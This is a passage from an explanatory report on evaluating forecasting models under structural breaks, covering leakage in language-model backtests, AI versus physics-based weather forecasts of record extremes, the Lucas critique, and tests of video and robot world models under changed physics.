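so leakage cancels as long as it affects both roles equally. With the January data, the older economist forecast 3.87% and the younger one 2.42%. The gap was 1.45 points in January, 1.70 in April and 0.38 in October.

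The weak point is the assumption of equal leakage. The older economist's description mentions the oil embargo and the stagflation of the 1970s, and so do many articles about the 2021 surge. The description could therefore draw the real outcome from the model's training data into the forecast. Stevanović replies that leakage would not produce a gap that shrinks over the year, and that the role without a history always gave a forecast between the other two.

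The first reply is weak. The forecasts are averages for the whole year, and by October the data already covered nine of the twelve months. For the remaining three months, the older economist forecast 5.9%, 5.5% and 5.2%, and the younger one 4.6%, 3.9% and 3.5%. The average gap was 1.5 points, about the same as in January. The yearly gap shrank because fewer months were left to forecast, which would have happened with or without leakage.

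Even if the assumption is correct, the method measures only how much a role changes the forecast. An evaluator can't use it to determine whether the model would have predicted the surge, because every forecast still contains the distortion λ.

### What goes wrong in language-model backtests

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that backtests, in which language models answer questions about past events, can leak information about the outcome through the questions, the search engine and the model's cutoff date.

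The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the evaluator can know the answer in 2025 only if it is no. Paleka and colleagues estimate that such reasoning can answer at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and at least 10% in another. In a third, a language model wrote the questions from later news reports, and even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. News coverage is also skewed towards things that happened. A company that collapsed early in the year gets little coverage later, so few of the generated questions will ask about its revenue in the autumn.

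It is just as hard to keep later information out of search results. Websites change without changing their publication date, and today's ranking methods reflect what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for Wuhan and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently. A forecaster using that search in a backtest of 2020 would get a hint about the pandemic. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) limited a news search by date, but it sometimes returned later articles that they had to remove.

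Search can still make forecasts worse after leaks are removed. Karkar and Chopra tested four language models on 150 questions from January to July 2025, with and without earlier news. News improved most of the models' scores on finance and sport but worsened them on entertainment and technology. In one case, a model correctly predicted that tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but predicted that they would when given headlines about a possible rise. Each subject had only 25 questions, so the differences between subjects are uncertain. But a model that treats rumours of change as change will tend to predict breaks that don't happen.

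Stated cutoff dates are also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. They concede that the answer may have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit on how recent its information can be, provided that nobody has since added newer facts to its system prompt.

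Even a clean backtest can reward the wrong forecaster if many of its questions depend on one event. Suppose a test has 100 questions that will all resolve as yes if a financial crisis happens and as no otherwise. If the chance of a crisis is 50%, a calibrated forecaster answers 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who answers 100% every time gets 0 if the crisis happens and 1 if it doesn't, which is worse on average. But if several forecasters make such bets in different directions, one of them will finish first with a perfect score of 0. Paleka and colleagues describe this risk for questions that depend on an election. A structural break creates the same dependence among questions about prices, jobs and politics, so a hundred answers about one crisis may provide little more evidence than a single answer.

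## Weather models tested on record-breaking events

Weather offers a cleaner test than economic data, where a backtest may contain only one crisis and the outcome may have leaked into the model's training data. A global model forecasts every part of the world at least twice a day, so one year provides many thousands of cases in which the weather broke a local record. AI weather models learn from a dataset with known start and end dates, so evaluators can check which conditions it contains.

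AI weather models can be compared with physics-based models, which calculate the weather from equations that hold at 45 °C just as they do at 25 °C. If an AI model is more accurate than a physics-based one in ordinary weather but less accurate in unfamiliar weather, the difficulty of forecasting the unfamiliar cases can't alone explain the reversal.

### Records in a stable climate and in a warming one

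Records can occur without a structural break. If the yearly maximum temperatures at some place were exchangeable, the latest of 40 years would have a 1 in 40 chance of setting a heat record. Hot and cold records would also be about equally common. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold records in 2020, a ratio of almost five to one. A warming climate would produce such an imbalance.

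Warming is a location shift for someone who forecasts a town's temperature from its own past, but it is mainly a covariate shift for a weather model, because the model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and air obeys the same physical laws in a warmer climate. Tests on record-breaking events therefore measure how well a model predicts from unfamiliar inputs. They are weaker evidence of how a model would perform after new legislation or a financial crisis, which can change how inputs relate to outcomes.

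Forecasting a rare event a few days ahead is a different task from predicting how the climate will respond to conditions nobody has observed. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) treats the two as separate goals for AI.

### The benchmark of 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues defined records using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For each calendar month and each cell of a grid with a spacing of about 28 km, they found the most extreme values between 1979 and 2017. Any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. They covered heat, cold and wind over land outside Antarctica, at midnight and noon UTC. They didn't raise the limits after a new record, because the models had not learned from it either. (One exception is the version of GraphCast used for 2020, which had also trained on 2018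 and 2019.)

The study tested three AI models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. It compared them with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

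This would be hard to detect in an overall score. Heat records made up about one in 1,100 of the cases in 2020, so even if their average squared error were ten times the usual, the overall average would rise by less than 1%.

The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the bias grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. HRES showed much less of this bias. The AI models also predicted too few records and tended to err on the same events, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

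### Whether the choice of cases decided the result

Scoring models only on records that happened favours those that predict too many, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they counted false alarms as well as missed records. When HRES and GraphCast caught the same share of records, a smaller share of HRES's alarms were false. Second, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate, although there were far fewer cases to compare.

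These checks concern which model won. The growth of the bias with the margin is a separate matter, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that selection alone can produce it. GraphCast learned by minimising squared error, so each of its forecasts estimates the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi learned by minimising absolute error, which makes the median the best forecast, but the median equals the average when the possible outcomes are spread symmetrically. Suppose that the possible temperatures tomorrow follow a normal distribution with mean 38 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and that the record is 40 °C. The best forecast is 38 °C by either measure. On the days when the temperature breaks the record, this forecast does as follows:

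| Days included | Average temperature | Average error of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 41.1 °C | −3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 42.7 °C | −4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 44.6 °C | −6.6 °C |

The error grows almost linearly even though the forecast has no cap, so the pattern Zhang and colleagues found is weak evidence of a cap.

But selection doesn't explain why HRES had a smaller bias. HRES is a single simulation of the atmosphere, not an average of many possible outcomes. If its forecasts were random draws from the same distribution, they would still average 38 °C. Their average error on record days would therefore be the same, and their root mean squared error would be larger.

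### Which data count as the truth

One possible explanation is the data used for scoring. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5, the dataset those models were trained on, and HRES against its own estimate of current conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives root mean squared errors for two-day-ahead forecasts of the records that appear in ERA5.

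| Model | Heat, scored on ERA5 | Heat, scored on HRES data | Wind, scored on ERA5 | Wind, scored on HRES data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

The AI models forecast heat better than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES does better when scored against its own data. The same reversal appears in cases chosen because both forecasts predicted a heat record, so the second check by Zhang and colleagues doesn't settle which is better. They also found that HRES beat operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when scored against the HRES data, but that dataset comes from HRES itself and may share its errors.

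The result for wind is more robust, because HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records whichever dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used to select the records or measure the errors.

### Newer models on the records of 2022

The models in this benchmark are no longer a good basis for judging AI forecasting. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, quotes an outside researcher who calls them an "older generation". Newer systems produce ensembles of forecasts, and individual forecasts can reach extreme values that an average would smooth away. Zhang and colleagues expected these systems to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because they learn from the same historical data.

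For heat, two studies from October 2026 found otherwise. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two operational AI ensembles from Google with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. It used HRES data as ground truth and scored all cases, including those in which no record was broken.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Heat records hotter than every member |
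|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles' probabilities were also close to calibrated. Records happened 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, and 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted.

The same AI models lost much of their advantage when scored against ERA5, and at some lead times the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records. Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days. But 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, so anyone using the highest member as a worst case would still have underestimated about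 half of the records. For the physics-based ensemble, the figure was 62–63%. These misses are probably partly because a forecast for a whole grid cell can't match every local peak.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year and measured how far each new record exceeded the old one, in standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. They scored the forecasts with the threshold-weighted CRPS. In two-day forecasts scored against ERA5, the AI models improved on the physics-based ensemble by 18–34% at the old heat record and by 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. If the models had a hard cap, their advantage should have shrunk beyond the old record.

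The second figure, however, rests on only 28 combinations of place and time with heat that extreme, and some may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times too often when judged against ERA5, so the AI models' advantage came mainly from fewer false alarms. For cold records equally far beyond the old limit, all four AI models also did better on the records that actually happened.

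One AI model forecast wind better than the physics-based ensemble at every threshold and lead time. Two others lost their advantage on extreme winds ten days ahead, and a small version of GenCast was worse throughout.

Wessel and colleagues defined records using the years up to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so some of the events they counted as records may have been within the range of its training data. Each study also covers a single year. The studies show that newer AI ensembles can forecast record heat at least as well as a leading physics-based ensemble, but not whether they could do so without similar events in their training data.

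There is less evidence on hybrid models, which combine AI with physics. The statistical correction in the table, a simple case, nearly eliminated the difference in missed records, though not in the Brier score. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a more complex hybrid, but only for one event, the July 2023 floods in northern China, and not in a systematic test on records. A regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 3 days ahead when a global physics-based model supplied the surrounding weather, and up to 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied it.

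### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

Removing a type of event from a model's training data directly tests whether the model can forecast something it has never seen. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this test on FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model. They removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which eliminated nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. As a control, they trained another version with the same amount of data removed at random but the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

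The control model predicted these storms about as well as a model trained on all the data, though both somewhat underestimated their strength. The model trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. It still matched the other models on global weather, Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and the paths of the strongest storms, so an evaluator who looked only at those results would have missed the failure.

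Sun and colleagues also trained two versions with strong cyclones removed from only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions did much better on Category 5 storms in that region than the version that had seen no strong cyclones anywhere, though usually not as well as the full model. The model could therefore learn from strong cyclones in another ocean. Strong storms outside the tropics hadn't helped in the same way, although their pressure can be just as low, because different physical processes drive them.

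*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a model that generates storms instead of forecasting them. Trained without the most extreme storms, the model still produced many in the excluded range. This doesn't contradict the forecasting result, because generating a plausible storm is a different task from predicting that a particular storm will become extreme.

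### The 2024 Dubai rainfall

Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that a storm on 16 April 2024 brought 144 mm of rain to Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, the region around the city received 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest total for that region in the AI models' training data was 33 mm.

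GraphCast and the European Centre's AI model both forecast more than 50 mm of rain for the Dubai storm five days ahead, and GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) considers two explanations. The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have applied what they had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the paper calls translocation. The training data contained many such storms between 20°N and 50°N, including one with 126 mm in 12 hours.

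To test whether GraphCast's successful forecast of the Dubai storm depended on data from other regions, researchers trained it further on data altered to cap rainfall from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged. The new version still forecast the winds and pressure correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm. GraphCast's original success had therefore depended on training data from storms far away.

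The test with altered data is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. The data contained many storms artificially capped at 30 mm, which taught the model a false rule instead of leaving it without examples above that limit. Training it from scratch without those storms would be a better test, but very expensive.

GraphCast also underestimated rare storms that were within the range of its training data. For five storms that brought 90 mm or more, its forecasts five days ahead peaked at 30 to 60 mm. Some of this shortfall comes from smoothing rather than a lack of similar storms in the training data. FuXi forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, so it could exceed the local maximum once the outcome was less uncertain.

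The Dubai storm shows that a record-breaking event in one place can resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. A stricter test would use only events more extreme than any similar event anywhere in that data. Such events are much rarer, which would shrink the large samples that make weather attractive to evaluators.

### Hurricane forecasts from 2023 to 2025

Google DeepMind's cyclone model has the strongest record in live use. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe training it on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. From 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of storms' paths, wind speeds and size were on average as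 accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made at least a day later. For each test year, the researchers retrained the model on data through the end of the previous year.

The model's live forecasts have been public since June 2025, and its position errors that year were also smaller than the physics-based ensemble's in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested a related Google model on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of the storms, that model gave the actual position a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did.

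These results are good evidence for trusting the forecasts of storm paths, but they don't test extrapolation. Sun and colleagues explain that a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, so their model could forecast the paths of Category 5 storms even though its training data included no strong cyclones.

Intensity is a harder test than location. The model that Chalumeau and colleagues examined placed peak winds well but made them too weak. DeepMind's cyclone model predicted intensity more accurately than a specialised physics-based model, but its training data included observed wind speeds in strong storms, and nobody appears to have retrained it without them.

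### AI models in a warmer climate

A climate emulator is an AI model that simulates the atmosphere for years instead of days. Its task is harder than a weather model's because small errors can build up over many more steps. For example, a model might forecast in six-hour steps, each of which pulls the temperature 10% of the way back towards the climate in its training data. If the world has become warmer, the forecast keeps 66% (0.9⁴) of the extra warmth after one day and only 1.5% after ten days. A pull of 0.1% per step would be hard to notice in a weather forecast, but it would leave only 23% of the extra warmth after a year, unless other inputs such as sea temperatures kept restoring it.

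Weather models avoid most of this error by starting each forecast from current conditions, much as robust devices do. But *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* points out that they still rely on physics-based models to estimate those conditions from observations.

There is some evidence that real AI weather models are biased towards the climate they trained on. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) describes earlier research that found this bias when models were given unfamiliar conditions. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) ran several AI models and a physics-based model on a storm that brought extreme rain to California in 2017, with the storm placed in a future climate and a pre-industrial one. Within 24 hours, one AI model had lost almost all of the difference that the future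 climate made, and another had lost nearly as much. The AI models also showed a weaker effect than the physics-based model for the smaller difference between the pre-industrial and present climates, especially over land.

These tests used short runs of weather models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't establish how well current emulators would do over decades. They also had to treat the physics-based model's output as the truth, because nobody can observe the same storm in another climate. Evaluators of climate emulators therefore lose one of the main advantages of testing weather forecasts, which is that the real outcome is known within days.

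## Tests of world-models when the rules or surroundings change

World models are often used to predict what will happen if a robot or planner takes one action instead of another. Taking a new action may change the relations the model learned, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. A model can therefore forecast accurately for years and still be useless for predicting the effects of actions.

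### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, examined the models that economists used to compare government policies. In general form, such a model is

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x contains the policy variables, θ the coefficients and ε the random shocks. To evaluate a policy, an economist inserts its values of x and simulates the result. This works only if F and θ stay the same under every policy. Lucas argued that they generally don't, because θ reflects people's decisions, and people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect. A new policy can therefore cause a structural break in the model that recommended it. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

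One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. Suppose that households spend a share k of their permanent income, which is the steady income they expect over the long run, and spend none of their temporary gains. A regression of spending on actual income then has the slope

k × Var(permanent income) / [Var(permanent income) + Var(temporary income)]

If k is 0.9 and 80% of the variation in income is permanent, the slope is 0.72. The equation forecasts spending well as long as incomes vary in the usual way. But a government that used it to simulate a one-off $1,000 rebate would predict $720 of extra spending, while households that recognised the rebate as temporary would spend none of it.

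Lucas accepted that the models of the time forecast well in the short term, but pointed out that this was partly because forecasters adjusted the intercept after a run of errors, a practice now called intercept correction. Such adjustments keep forecasts accurate while θ drifts, but they give no information about θ under an untried policy. Short-term accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model can accurately simulate the effects of such a policy. Rossi adds that a successful policy can make a good predictor look useless. If a central bank offsets every rise in inflation that it sees coming, the signs it reacts to will stop predicting inflation.

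A model used to choose actions can fail in a similar way even if nobody's expectations change. Suppose the owner of the cold-drinks shop offers a discount only on cold days, and a discount always adds 10 sales. She sells 180 bottles on cold days, with the discount, and 220 on hot days, without it. A model that knows only the price will correctly forecast her average sales at each price, but it will also predict that she would sell 40 more bottles a day at full price than at a discount. In fact, discounting every day would sell 10 more bottles a day than never discounting. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) describes the same weakness in its survey of world models that respond to a user's actions, finding that they still rely mainly on correlations and may get cause and effect wrong.

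### What a test has to change

People often use evidence for a modest claim about a world model to support a stronger one. The table sets out four claims, using a model that gives driving directions in a city as the example.

| Claim | Test that supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts well in familiar settings | New cases of the usual kind | New trips across the city |
| It predicts well in new conditions under the same rules | Situations that were rare or absent in training | Trips with forced detours |
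| It can apply new rules that someone describes to it | A changed mechanism, with a description | The city reverses a one-way street and announces it |
| It can adapt to new rules that nobody has announced | A changed mechanism, with only observations to go on | The city reverses the street without notice |

An unannounced structural break requires the ability in the last row, which is also the one that researchers have tested least.

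### A taxi model sent on detours

Even in familiar settings, predicting the next step well may require very little knowledge. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

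They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. One model learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points, another from the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. Nearly all of each model's next turns were legal. To simulate detours, they replaced some turns with random legal ones and let the model continue. The table shows the share of complete routes that were valid.

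| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns. If the test routes were similar, about two-thirds of them would have had no detour at the 1% rate. This is close to the 69% of routes that were valid, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid.

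The models trained on shortest routes and random walks were equally reliable without detours, so that result didn't indicate which would handle detours better. Random walks probably prepared the model better because they contain the kind of wandering that a detour causes. The map never changed, so this tested the models in new conditions under the same rules. It doesn't show how any of them would respond if the city closed a street.

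Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Because it contained impossible streets, they concluded that the model had not learned the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's internal activity and concluded instead that it had learned a good map and was using it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from this activity at least 90% of the time. When they edited the activity to place the taxi next to its destination, the model usually chose the right turn from the new position.

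Its errors came mainly from losing track of its position, especially on long trips when the destination was still far away. Such positions made up only 0.1% of those on ordinary trips, but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map. Strengthening the internal signal for the correct position reduced the share of trips with an illegal turn from 8.5% to 2.7%. In contrast, the same method could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections from the activity of the two models trained on shortest routes, so those models probably had no accurate map to use. A passenger would notice little difference between these faults, but a developer might fix the first by adding long trips to the training data, while the second might require replacing most of the data.

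### Orbits without Newton's law

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned anything like this law. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on each planet. If the model had learned Newton's mechanics, those examples should have been enough, because the force follows directly from masses and positions.

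The model's force predictions were poor. In a larger version of the test, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three didn't include distance. When they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

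In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions the network could see. When it could see only two, they could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.999). When it could see 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The network with the longer history also made more accurate long-range forecasts, so an evaluator who chose by accuracy would have picked the Kepler-like network, which encoded the ellipse more clearly than the force.

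Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would cope better with radically new situations. But even a network that had learned the force law would make a wrong forecast if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would escape, while the network would forecast that it would stay in orbit. Liu and colleagues gave every simulated sun the same mass, so the network would still use the old value and, like the shop owner with the exact equation, would need to update it.

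### Video models near a tipping point

Many recent world models take an image, often with a text prompt, and generate a video of the next few seconds. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of these models on pairs of nearly identical images with different outcomes, such as a box just short of the point where it would fall off a table and the same box just past that point. A model passes a pair only if both videos show the right outcome. Random guessing would pass 25% of pairs, and always predicting the same outcome would pass none.

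The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 31.3% of pairs based on real scenes and 5.3% of simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. Most models scored below chance because they usually gave both images the same outcome. When the researchers moved objects the same distance without crossing the tipping point, the models changed their predictions about as often as when objects crossed it, so the changes weren't a response to the physics.

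Newer and larger models did only slightly better. In Nvidia's Cosmos family, the average rose from 10.3% for Cosmos-Predict2.5 to 13.7% for Cosmos3-Super. The scoring was strict, with unclear videos counted as wrong, but other AI systems did well on the same images. Gemini 4 Argon, answering in words, got both outcomes right in 87.3% of the real pairs, and in 93.3% when it could write code to measure the image. When the prompt included the correct outcome, the best video model's average rose to 73.7%. The video models therefore mainly had trouble predicting what would happen, although they also had some trouble drawing it. A planner that must predict whether a box will fall would currently do better by measuring the image than by generating a video.

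These tests kept the laws of physics unchanged. *WorldPhy* (2026) tested 13 world models on robot tasks and also found persistent weaknesses in how the models handled contact and support between objects.

### Video models under changed gravity

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten video models to continue scenes under different levels of gravity, friction and initial speed, and stated the new values in the prompt. To measure the gravity in a generated video, they tracked the objects and searched for the value at which a physics simulator best reproduced their motion. On physically correct videos, this method had an error of 3.6%.

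In the generated videos, the typical gap between the requested and measured gravity ranged from 73.5% for the best model, MiniMax-H3, to 140.3% for the worst. The rank correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and +0.16 for all ten models, compared with +0.77 for correct videos. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², the motion in one MiniMax-H3 video matched a gravity of 11.8 m/s², stronger than Earth's. MiniMax-H3 dates from July 2026, so the problem isn't confined to old models.

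Further training considerably reduced one model's errors. The researchers trained it on 16 types of interaction and tested it on four others. On those four, its gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, depending on the version, and its speed error fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. But the four types contained no new objects and no values outside the training range, so the result is evidence only about new combinations of familiar conditions. Reducing the gravity error also didn't guarantee that the model would predict the right events. On pairs of videos where a small change should alter the outcome, one version's success rate fell from 8.3% to 4.8% with one style of prompt.

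*PhysEditWorld* (2026) reports a similar improvement in an example with three levels of gravity. Before further training, the same base model barely responded to the requested gravity. Afterwards, objects accelerated faster when the requested gravity was stronger. Developers can therefore train a model to handle changes they foresee, but they may not foresee a structural break.

In all these tests, the prompt described the change. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) left the model to infer it. They gave the video model DynamiCrafter two frames of a falling object, and the distance between the object's positions in the two frames depended on gravity. In every video they could measure, the object hardly fell, whatever the gravity. This is weak evidence about current models, because DynamiCrafter is an older model and the scenes were simple drawings. But leaving the model to infer the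 new gravity is closer to an unannounced break than stating it in the prompt.

### Whether world models show their uncertainty

A video model usually produces one predicted future without giving its probability. A user can generate several videos with different random seeds (the numbers that start the sampling process) and treat the differences between them as a measure of uncertainty. For this measure to be useful after a break, the videos should differ more when the model's predictions become less reliable.

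Khanbayov and Kurban's results suggest that the spread between seeds is a poor guide to whether a prediction is right. For every requested gravity between 5 and 15 m/s², CogVideoX produced about 11.4 with one seed and about 7.1 with another, so the spread stayed much the same however far the request was from either value. For a bouncing ball, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter both produced almost perfectly elastic bounces with every measurable seed, even when the prompt asked for a ball that barely bounced. A user who relied on the spread would have been most confident in the prediction for that prompt, which was completely wrong.

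*WorldBench* (2026) found the opposite problem in another group of video models, whose outputs varied greatly on the same task. Wide variation is little use as a warning if it also occurs in ordinary conditions. Luo and colleagues generated only one video per image, and the *PhysResponse* tests used a single seed, so neither shows whether newer models' outputs vary more when the physics changes. Researchers could also train several copies of a model and compare their predictions, but the copies may share a fault, just as several AI weather models made similar errors on record-breaking events.

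### How errors compound over a rollout

A world model can predict further ahead by using each prediction as the input for the next, producing a chain called a rollout. Small errors can accumulate along the rollout, and a slight change in the environment can ruin a long forecast without having an obvious effect on a short one.

Suppose that a robot's world model predicts its sideways position after each step, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 mm. The robot then moves to a slightly sloping floor, which pushes it an extra 0.5 mm sideways per step. If errors simply add up, the average error after T steps is 0.5T mm, but the model's own standard deviation grows only to √T mm. The coverage of its 90% intervals is

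Φ(1.645 − 0.5√T) − Φ(−1.645 − 0.5√T)

| Steps ahead | Average error | 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 mm | ±1.6 mm | 86% |
| 10 | 5 mm | ±5.2 mm | 52% |
| 50 | 25 mm | ±11.6 mm | 3% |

The model's stated uncertainty increases with the horizon, but only because of the random errors it made on the old floor. An evaluator who checked only single steps would see 86% coverage instead of 90% and might conclude that the slope hardly mattered.

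Errors can also shrink or grow from one step to the next. If each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error δ, the total after T steps is

δ(aᵀ − 1) / (a − 1)

With δ at 0.5 mm, the average error after 50 steps is about 5 mm if a is 0.9, as it might be when the robot follows a groove, and about 58 cm if a is 1.1, as it might be when the robot balances on a ridge.

In orbit forecasts by Liu and colleagues, a network trained only on exact positions made small errors that grew, and within 50 steps the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the training inputs made the forecasts much more stable, because the network learned to continue from slightly wrong positions. This helps with the model's own small errors but would not correct a persistent error caused by a change in gravity.

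A robot can limit compounding by observing its actual position after each action and planning again from there, much as weather models start each forecast from current conditions. It can also use the latest error to correct its next prediction. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) applies this idea to robots affected by disturbances such as a water current or a badly calibrated motor. It estimates what would have happened if the robot had taken a different action:

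estimated outcome = observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action)

If the disturbance continues, the robot can use the same sum to predict the result of its next action. This is a form of intercept correction. Suppose an underwater vehicle receives a command to move 1 m, but a current pushes it back 0.3 m, so it moves only 0.7 m. For a command to move 2 m, the corrected prediction is 0.7 + (2 − 1) = 1.7 m, which is right if the current pushes it back by 0.3 m again.

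The method assumes that the disturbance has nearly the same effect whichever action the robot takes. If a damaged propeller had reduced every movement by 30%, the vehicle would also have moved 0.7 m after the first command, but only 1.4 m after the second. The vehicle can't tell the current from the damaged propeller after a single observation, but it can by trying a command of a different size, an option a weather forecaster doesn't have.

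## Live forecasts and deployed systems that met a break

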